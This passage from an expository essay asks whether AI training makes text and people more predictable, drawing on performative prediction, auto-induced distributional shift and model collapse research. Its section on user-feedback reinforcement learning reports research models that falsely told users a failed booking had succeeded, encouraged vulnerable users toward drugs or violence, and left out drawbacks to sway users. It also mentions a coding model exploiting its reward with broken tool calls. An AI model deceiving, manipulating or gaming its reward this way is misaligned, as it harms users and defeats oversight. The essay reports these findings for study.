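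So the theory's prediction depends heavily on where the preferences come from. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify them.

### A model with neither term

A purely pretrained language model has no evident counterpart to either term, since it has no prior preferences and its loss doesn't reward seeking out informative text. So neither standard reply gives a reason to think that such a model wouldn't prefer a more predictable world if it acted to reduce its surprise.

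Friston's answer, applied to text, is that the model expects the varied text people write, so a web full of one repeated sentence would be very surprising. This rules out some kinds of dullness, but it doesn't protect variety in general. Suppose that, in some context, people write "tea" 60 per cent of the time and "coffee" 40 per cent, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. Its average surprise is about 0.97 bits. If everyone wrote "tea", it would fall to −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits. A system that acted only to reduce its surprise would therefore prefer that everyone wrote "tea". An information term could reverse this preference if the system could learn something about the writer from the choice of word.

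All of this assumes that the model acts to reduce its surprise, and it isn't clear that a pretrained model acts in the theory's sense. An agent uses expected free energy to rank plans, so it needs several plans and a prediction of what each would lead to. A model has no such choice of plans during pretraining. When it later generates text, it produces likely sentences, but the program that runs it doesn't compare possible answers by how predictable they would make future text on the web.

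Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to make models tend to modify the world, "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective". Their paper doesn't discuss the dark room or expected free energy, and it doesn't identify what would compare possible outputs by their later effects. The model might learn to make that comparison itself. Training might also make it, without any planning by the model, if it favoured weights whose outputs had made later text easier to predict, as natural selection can favour behaviour that no animal planned.

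Training would do this only if weight updates reflected how the model's earlier outputs affected the text it now has to predict, rather than treating that text as given. The period over which training counts these effects also matters, as it did for the occupant of the dark room. If the easier text appears only in the next model's training data, the network with the lower loss may share no weights with the one that made the text easier.

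## Whether training rewards a model for making the world predictable

Text could become easier to predict through drift, selection or steering. In drift, developers keep retraining a model on text that its earlier outputs have changed, and small differences from human writing accumulate. In selection, developers compare several models and keep those that scored well partly because they had changed their own data. In steering, a model learns to change its future data because doing so lowers its later loss.

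All three can change the web in the same way, but only steering resembles the behaviour in the dark room problem, where an organism arranges its surroundings so that little surprises it. Drift requires no more agency than a photocopier has when copies of copies get darker. Research on forecasts that affect their own outcomes helps distinguish the three.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

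If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and analyzes what happens when developers train models on the resulting data. A performative prediction can also defeat itself, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and so many take it that it jams.

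The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s. Their argument can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Forecast and outcome are equal at that point, so the forecast comes true even though people have reacted to it.

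Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to trained models. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use a model with those weights. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

performative risk(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that neither property implies the other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who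 hears nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of the performative risk into two terms. Let L(θ₁, θ₂) be the average loss of a model with weights θ₁ on the data that a model with weights θ₂ would produce. Then

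∇L(θ, θ) = ∇₁L + ∇₂L

The fitting term, ∇₁L, is how the loss changes when the predictions change and the data stay the same. The influence term, ∇₂L, is how the loss changes when the data change and the predictions stay the same. Ordinary retraining follows only the fitting term, because it reduces the loss on the latest data and treats those data as fixed.

To follow the influence term, a developer would have to know how changing the weights would change the data. Izzo and colleagues estimate this by comparing earlier deployments, but their method needs at least as many deployments as the model has parameters. The largest K2 model has 375 billion parameters, so nobody could apply the method directly to a model of that size. Reinforcement learning is another way to follow the term, since it tries different outputs and scores the results.

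### One word in a feedback loop

Suppose that in some context people choose word A 60 per cent of the time and word B otherwise, and that a model writes half of all new text. If the model gives A a probability of p and samples faithfully, A's share of the new text is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × p = 0.3 + 0.5p

A model that has learned p = 0.6 produces text in which the share is also 0.6, so retraining changes nothing. If the model had mistakenly learned p = 0.8, each round of retraining would halve the error, moving p to 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.625.

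*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves this for language models in general. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and human text by the model-written share of the data. The gap still closes if the human share shrinks from round to round, as long as the sum of the human shares grows without limit. The gap closes much more slowly if developers also keep all the old text. If they add equal amounts of human and model text each round, it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the gap left after round 10 would take until about round 1,000 to fall to a tenth of its size. The proof assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and people whose habits stay the same.

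The model's influence can also be estimated from the retraining steps. In the sequence 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, the second change is half the first, which matches the model's half share of the text. A developer could then calculate the human figure without seeing any purely human text, as (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Hardt derives this two-step method for a similar linear case. It would fail if the model didn't sample faithfully or if its influence varied over time.

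Developers often make a model favour its likelier words when it writes. Suppose the program that runs the model squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so that the model writes A with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.6 this is 0.69, so A's share of the new text is 0.646. The next model learns that share and sharpens it, which raises A's share to 0.685. The share then rises to 0.712 and eventually settles at 0.75, where the model writes A 90 per cent of the time. The entropy of the word choice, which is also the average loss of a model that fits it exactly, falls from 0.971 to 0.811 bits. The text has become more predictable, even though training only fitted each model to the text it received.

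Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example with photographs of healthcare workers. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes nurses from doctors and two thirds of the labels are "nurse", a classifier that always picks the likeliest label will call everyone a nurse. One that samples will keep the proportion at two thirds. They also prove a limit on this kind of drift. If a model's output is never more biased than its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m human examples and k model-written ones, the total added bias is at most

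δ × (m + k) / m

In the word example, sharpening raises A's share by at most about 15 percentage points above its share in the training text. When m equals k, the limit is therefore about 30 points, the gap between the model's final 90 per cent and people's 60.

When Taori and Hashimoto ran such loops on a language model, its text became more toxic and more repetitive. Sampling was much more stable than beam search, a method that looks for the most likely sequence of words. Drift can strengthen or weaken what was there before. In experiments, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeated training could amplify, reduce or reverse a model's political lean, depending on the human data. Drift can also make text less predictable. If the program in the word example took square roots instead of squares, A's share would fall below 60 per cent and the entropy would rise.

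Now suppose that the model samples faithfully and that training follows the influence term as well. At p = 0.6 the fitting term is zero because the model already matches the text. The influence term is

−0.5 × log₂(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ −0.29 bits per unit of p

Raising p by 0.01 would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.003 bits by making A more common. The two terms cancel at p ≈ 0.82, where A makes up 71 per cent of the text.

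| Model | Probability it gives A | A's share of the text | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully, ordinary retraining | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.971 |
| Sharpens its output, ordinary retraining | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| Samples faithfully, trained on both terms | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.921 |

The sharpening model ends up with the lowest loss of the three, so a fall in loss or entropy is poor evidence of steering. The direction of the model's errors is more informative. While the text drifts, the model gives A too low a probability, such as the 0.6 it has learned when A's share of the text has reached 0.646. A steering model gives A a probability higher than its share, such as 0.82 when the share is 0.71. Ordinary retraining would correct that error and return the model to 0.6, so steering would last only if something kept rewarding it.

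*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this overshoot is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, if a forecaster takes its own influence into account, the forecast that maximises its expected score almost never matches what it expects to happen once the forecast is out. The result covers the logarithmic score, which is a language model's loss with the sign reversed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and constructs others that don't.

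Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate if published. Retraining from slightly above 60 per cent leads to 90, and from slightly below leads to 10, so drift alone makes this world more predictable. A forecaster choosing among the three by expected loss would reject 60 per cent, which has a loss of 0.971 bits. The other two each have a loss of 0.469 bits, so it would have no reason to prefer 10 per cent, where the bank probably survives.

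How much a model could gain by steering depends heavily on its share of the text. If the model in the word example wrote 5 per cent of new text instead of half, the best p would be about 0.605, and steering would save less than 0.0001 bits. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the general point that a firm with little power to move people can't do better than ordinary supervised learning. A developer whose model wrote much of the text in a specialised field would have more to gain than one whose model contributed a little to the whole web. Steering would also make it harder for the model to learn from the world. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

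### Why pretraining ignores consequences

The 2023 forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls a model consequence-blind if it chooses its outputs without regard to their effect on the future. It argues that pretraining on human text optimizes for such a model, because the model's predictions can't change text that people have already written. The influence term in the gradient is therefore zero, so leaving it out makes no difference.

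A consequence-blind model can still work out what comes next. Predicting a chess move well may require thinking about the opponent's replies. The network can also use calculations from earlier positions in a text at later ones, so training shapes the earlier calculations to help with later predictions. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments, researchers at the AI company Conjecture blocked this effect of training in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance fell minimally in the smallest model and by more in larger ones.

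Training on existing text doesn't reward a model for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict. A comment under the post gives an example using pairs of numbers. Suppose that in the training data a 0 is always followed by another 0, while a 1 is followed by something much harder to predict. A model that wrote 0 more often could predict the second number more easily. But training doesn't push it to predict 0 more often, because the program supplies the real first number whatever the model predicted.

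Once a corpus includes text that models wrote or influenced, the data depend partly on what models do. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that the argument for consequence-blindness then partly breaks down, and leaves open how this affects the training goal. The influence term in the gradient is no longer zero, but ordinary training still omits it. Adding model-written text to the corpus is therefore enough to cause drift, but steering requires another source of the omitted term.

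If models wrote all new text and sampled faithfully, the text would match whatever probability p the latest model gave to A, so retraining would leave p unchanged, whether it was 0.6 or 0.9. A model trained on both terms could reduce its loss to zero by always writing A. Human text in the loop therefore pulls a drifting model back towards what people write and limits how much a steering model could gain.

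A consequence-blind training method might also produce a model that isn't consequence-blind. For example, a model that has learned to continue a politician's speech will write text meant to influence voters, because such speeches are meant to do that. The text serves the politician's aims and wouldn't necessarily make later text easier to predict. The post also reports that larger models often detect that they are generating text rather than predicting existing text, since generated text differs from the corpus. Some readers doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration. If the claim is right, a capable model would have to extend what it learned from other people's text to a case where its own predictions help determine the text it is predicting. Pretraining on human text includes no examples of this.

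### The explanation that spreads

In Kulveit's example, ChatGPT teaches many people a good way to explain a formula, and the next model learns it from what they write. This is mainly drift, because training doesn't reward a computation for having caused the text it predicts. If a human teacher had invented the same explanation and people had copied it just as widely, the next corpus would be the same, and training would reinforce the same computation by the same amount.

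*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* expects training to pick computations that were "successful in pulling the world of words in their direction". This is a kind of selection inside the network, since a computation whose output spread will fit the new corpus better than one whose output people ignored. But it favours whatever people copy, which needn't be predictable. If ChatGPT had offered ten good explanations of the formula and readers had spread them all, the text about it would be more varied than before, and training would still reinforce the computations behind all ten. If the developer trained the next model from scratch, the new network would have to find these computations again rather than keep them.

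The post's stronger suggestion is that training could favor calculations that reduce the loss through their effect on the world. A model would be steering if it learned to produce an explanation because doing so would make later text easier to predict. The post's example does not compare that explanation with others by their effect on the later loss.

### Small tests for steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments to test which training methods lead a learner to change its own data. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to cause it may be hidden, meaning that it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

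In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and lowers the next step's expected loss by the first number's variance. A learner fails the test if it accepts the higher loss now to reduce the loss later.

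Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, almost never giving up accuracy to make the next step easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, because selection between learners, unlike gradient descent, rewarded making later numbers easier to predict. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict afterwards, so it scored well and the program copied it.

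A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step, but having cooperated at the previous step earns 1 more. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Training counts only the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect. With population-based training, agents again often failed to do so, and failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

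Some agents failed without any population. Krueger and colleagues trained 30 agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and 10 of them learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so cooperation tended to coincide with higher rewards and looked better than it was. Agents learned to cooperate only when the researchers chose starting conditions to encourage it, and otherwise they all learned to defect. Still, this is a second way training can respond to a learner's influence without explicitly calculating future effects.

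The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran many copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so if a learner made its surroundings easier, the next learner got the benefit. In both tests this reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time. Context swapping was less reliable with only ten learners and copying after every step. Agents in that setup still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

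Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where it made no significant difference to how much users changed. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, which selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks, produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and their interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those from population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping suits this setting badly because the groups of users become less alike, so a recommender that moves to another group faces a different task.

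Of the systems in these experiments, the recommender comes closest to making its world predictable, because developers selected it for accurate prediction and its audience narrowed, typically to a single type of user. But the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users. They found that selection can increase this change, though their result is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real website.

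No one appears to have published a replication of these tests on a language model. The results would be hard to interpret, because the tests assess training methods, and a pretrained model's behavior could come from its earlier training instead. If the model cooperated with its future self, it might only be imitating people who plan ahead, or its training data might have included descriptions of the test. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by training small language models from scratch on a corpus in which certain word choices make later documents easier to predict. They could train some by ordinary retraining and others with selection between copies, then see which learned to make those choices.

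### Choosing which models to keep

Developers also select between models, but this rewards a model for influencing its data only if each candidate has had time to change its own data and the developer then scores it on that data. Comparing candidates on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward influence, because every candidate gets the same text.

In the word example, which candidate a developer keeps depends on whether the candidates write for the same community. Suppose that two candidates sample faithfully, the first giving A a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.7. If each supplies half of the text in a separate community, their losses on the text that comes back are 0.971 and 0.942 bits. The developer keeps the second candidate, although it predicts 0.7 and A's share of its community's text is only 0.65. If both write for the same community, each supplying a quarter of the text, A's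 share is 0.625 for both. The losses are then 0.956 and 0.973 bits, so the developer keeps the first candidate, whose prediction is closer to A's share.

The public web is more like the shared community. If one company's model made web text easier to predict, its competitors' next models would benefit too, much as context swapping passes a learner's gains to the next learner. This shared benefit is a good reason to doubt that competition between pretrained models currently rewards steering. That reason would be weaker if one developer's models dominated the text in some field, or if developers trained mainly on what their own users wrote.

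Trials with live users are more like separate communities, because each version of a product temporarily has its own group of users. OpenAI and Cursor have run such trials before or after an update. A version can do well by changing who uses it. If programmers who dislike a tool's suggestions stop using it, the acceptance rate among the rest may rise even though the suggestions are no better. Users left the simulated news site in a similar way. But developers typically compare a few candidates over days or weeks, whereas Krueger and colleagues found frequent failures only with large populations and short intervals.

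Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, can pass on a habit of steering people but doesn't by itself create one. If the developer chose the teacher because it did best in a trial, and it did so partly by changing its users, the student may inherit whatever behaviour changed them. If the developer keeps only reasoning that led to correct answers in mathematics, however, that selection doesn't reward influencing people.

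### Reward from users

Reinforcement learning on users' reactions is a more direct route to steering, because it scores outputs by what people do next. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, they collected its conversations, used other language models to simulate the users' reactions, and trained it towards replies that users rated highly and away from those they rated badly.

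Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted approval for them. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such replies. The model identified those users from clues in their descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

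Another scenario comes closer to steering in the sense of changing later inputs. A simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation and may then rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead and raised its later score. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. Their conversations were also very short. When they tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

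The remedies worked only in part. Filling up to 75 per cent of the training data with standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, particularly when only a few users were vulnerable.

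Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, which confirms that live training can teach a model to exploit its reward. In both cases, training rewarded approval or successful edits rather than predictability, and a surprising answer can please a user. Training on approval might make a company's users easier to predict, but only if more predictable users also tended to give better ratings.

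Cursor's Tab model is an exception, because it is rewarded when a programmer accepts its prediction of their next edit. If its suggestions led programmers to write more uniform code, their later edits would be easier to predict and the model could receive more reward. But the reward for a suggestion doesn't directly include its effect on how predictable edits are the following week. Cursor could select for that effect by assigning several versions of the model to separate groups of programmers for months and keeping the version with the highest acceptance rate.

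## Whether text and people are becoming more predictable

If drift, selection or steering operates on a large scale, text should be getting easier to predict, and the people who write it may be too. Researchers have looked for this by repeatedly training models on model output, running writing experiments, and comparing posts, papers and web pages from different years. Most of the effects they found look like drift, and some apparent trends are unrelated to AI.

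### When models learn from models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several rounds. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise in bits. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34, which means average surprise fell from about 6.8 to 5.1 bits per token. Later models had higher perplexity on real articles. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, note that perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level.

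Over the rounds, more of the text that the models wrote was easy for the first model to predict, but some became extremely improbable because errors built up. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one model wrote of a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and then most of their variety.

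A small example shows why rare content disappears first when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a text has 100 words, one of which is "marmalade". A model that has learned the word frequencies exactly gives "marmalade" a probability of 0.01. If it then writes 100 words, choosing each at random from those frequencies, the chance that "marmalade" never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't come back. A word that makes up half the text has only about one chance in 10³⁰ of disappearing in one round. If every model writes 100 words, the chance that "marmalade" has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two rounds and 73 per cent after five.

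This process has no bias against "marmalade". The word's expected share of the text stays at 1 per cent, because runs in which it becomes more common offset those in which it becomes rarer. But once its share reaches zero, it stays there. Geneticists call the equivalent process genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a harmless gene by chance. A larger corpus protects common words but not the rarest ones. If a word occurs once in M tokens, a new sample of M tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of omitting it, for any large M.

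Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text by beam search, which sharpened their models' output, as in the example of words A and B. Their models therefore drifted through sharpening as well as through losing words by chance.

### Keeping the old text

"Marmalade" can't vanish from the training data if the original 100 words stay in it. After ten rounds, each adding 100 new words, it would still make up at least one word in 1,100. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. The loss on the original stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

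They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n units. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only a fraction 1/i of the data in round i, and it adds 1/i² units of error. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64 units

however many rounds there are.

The experiments are less reassuring about variety than about average loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the test included no human text. In a similar test on photographs of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses. Rare details contribute little to average loss, so a model can stop producing many of them while its average loss barely changes.

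Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a serious threat, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. For example, Dohmatob and colleagues concluded that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, but they counted much milder damage as collapse than researchers who look for a loss that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect loss to grow without limit under realistic conditions. They expect models to lose some rare content but can't say how much or how fast.

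Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, repeat the older view that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. This is plausible for a series of models that is never trained on human text again, but it conflicts with Hardt's proof that retraining brings a model back towards human text as long as enough human text keeps arriving. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a loss significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a series of models whose output returned to human text would have recovered.

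Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. When a third of the data was web pages rephrased by a model, large training runs reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. They also tested textbook chapters that a model had written from a few keywords. Models trained on one third textbooks eventually did better than those trained on web text alone, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did worse. Rephrased pages were probably less risky because they keep much of what their human authors wrote, whereas the chapters contain only what the model supplied. The study covers a single round of training, so it doesn't show whether small harms would add up if each new model were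 trained on the output of the previous one.

### Writing with a chatbot's help

Experiments on people let researchers decide who gets help from a language model. In one by Doshi and Hauser, some writers of short stories received an idea from a model and others worked alone. Stories by writers who had received one idea resembled each other more than unaided stories did, by 0.56 standard deviations. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-analysed the 293 stories using three other models to measure similarity and found effects of 0.29 to 0.50. The assisted stories were also 10 to 17 per cent longer, but the extra length didn't account for the whole effect.

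*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises similar experiments. In one, essays by different people were more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In another, ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas overlapped more.

Asking a model to polish a finished text also narrows the range of styles. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite texts people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the type of text.

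These studies measure how similar texts are, not how predictable they are. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measures predictability directly, by having GPT-2, a small model from 2019, score personal narratives before and after other models rewrote them. Rewriting lowered the average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are reductions of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.06 bits per token. All three systems began as next-token predictors, so the large differences between their results suggest that post-training and settings matter more than the training in prediction they share.

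Whether model-written text is more predictable can also depend on the measure. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that GPT-2 predicted machine text better than human text, with a perplexity of 30.2 compared with 40.0. But the compression program gzip shrank the human text further, to 54 per cent of its original size compared with 59 per cent for the machine text. Gzip has no model of English and saves space mainly by finding repeated strings, so it compresses a story well if the same phrases recur. GPT-2 can predict a text well even if no phrase occurs twice, as long as each word is typical in its context.

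Something similar may explain a finding about news articles. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that models used less varied sentence constructions than journalists, though most of the models used a more varied vocabulary. Combining the output of all the models didn't restore the missing variety, because they favoured the same common constructions. The entropy of constructions was 3.265 in the combined text and 3.342 in the human articles. The models included early LLaMA and Falcon systems, so newer ones may differ.

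In all these cases, a model's output changed what text exists, which is the first step of drift. None of the experiments involved training a model on the resulting text, so they can't show selection or steering.

### Trends in what people publish

Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell what caused a change. Sourati and colleagues examined 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers, mostly from 2018 to 2024. The variance in writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it was already declining before the release, and afterwards it declined nearly three times as fast. Chatbots may have sped up that decline, but they can't have started it.

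Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of past values and there were only 83 months of data. Even a firmer result would not show whether people had changed how they write. If some authors had a chatbot write for them, the overall variance could fall while everyone else wrote as before.

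*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, have become more alike in their syntax, though not necessarily in their ideas. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT's release showed the same trend, so newcomers don't explain it. Contests with more AI-written code had more similar entries. The similarity was greatest in routine parts of the code, which contestants probably leave to AI assistants. These findings fit the view that models fill in whatever people don't specify, and give little reason to think people's own ideas are converging.

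Some reported trends have turned out to be measurement errors. Researchers often compare large numbers of texts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and calculating how similar the lists are. Liu used this method in an earlier study of two political forums on Reddit, which seemed to show that conservative users' comments had become more alike after late 2022, relative to a previous downward trend in similarity.

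Liu and Shu then found that the measure had mostly tracked the length of the comments. With the model used in the earlier study, longer comments get more similar embeddings whatever they are about. Cutting the same 20,000 comments to 150 words rather than 10 changed their measured similarity by eight times the reported effect. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The measured similarity therefore fell and then levelled off, which looked like a rise compared with the earlier trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservative and liberal users.

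Liu and Shu found the same problem in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but an increase in their length explained the whole effect. After correcting for length, they found no sign that either platform had become more uniform because of chatbots. On the political forums, left-wing and right-wing users wrote more alike by 2022 than in 2019, but that change came before ChatGPT.

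News can also make people write more alike for a while. Comments in different threads became more similar around the time of 30 major political events, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. A researcher who compares the few months before and after a chatbot's release could easily mistake the effect of a busy news period for an effect of AI.

Some researchers count words that chatbots favour, rather than comparing embeddings. Liu and Shu recommend such counts as a check because they don't share the problem with length. In papers, though, a rising count mainly suggests that more authors use chatbots, since an author can paste in a whole paragraph. A rise in unscripted speech would be better evidence that people had changed, because speakers have to produce the words themselves. Even then, a new word can make speech more varied until it displaces the alternatives.

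### A missing measurement

The most direct test would measure the average surprise of web text each month with a fixed language model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published this. The closest, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), took monthly samples of newly archived English web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. It found no relation between how much AI text a month's sample contained and how well its pages compressed with gzip (a correlation of −0.02). It also found no significant loss of variety in style.

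They did find that AI-written pages were 33 per cent more alike in meaning than other pages, and that months with more AI text had more similar pages overall. Given Liu and Shu's results, this analysis would be worth repeating with paragraphs of equal length. *Future of AI Models* (2025) reports that the similarity of web text began rising before chatbots, and attributes this partly to older language software. A change in text length or subject matter might explain the rise just as well.

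The GPT-2 perplexities of 30.2 and 40.0 differ by about 0.4 bits per token. If Visokay and colleagues are right that about a quarter of crawlable pages contain AI text, and if that difference held for all of those pages, AI text would lower the web's average surprise by about 0.1 bits per token. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people wrote much of the text on some of those pages. About four fifths of the growth in AI text also came from poorly connected sites, so what most people read may have changed less.

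A long series for books shows how such a measurement can mislead. *Institutional Books* (2026) used a small modern language model to score scanned books. The typical surprise fell from about 2.5 bits per byte in the 17th century to 1.4 in the mid-19th and 1.0 by the mid-20th, before chatbots existed. Scans of old books contain more errors, and a model trained mostly on modern text is worse at predicting old spelling and vocabulary. Similarly, a model trained on the web of 2026, which includes a lot of AI text, might predict recent pages well because they resemble its training data. A fair series would need a model trained only on text from before 2022, and ideally a second one trained on recent text for comparison.

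### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people in news feeds and video apps, have been influencing their own data for much longer than chatbots have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and others have argued that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to steer its users toward more predictable behavior, because it can then more reliably choose items they will click on.

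Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site that combines two mechanisms. First, people who have seen a false news story tend to rate it as more accurate afterwards, so exposure may increase their interest in similar stories. Second, people leave a service that doesn't suit them. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. This may improve its predictions about its readers even if no reader changes their mind.

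Selecting recommenders for accuracy increased these changes, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Below that level, the selected recommenders changed their users less than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of their influence.

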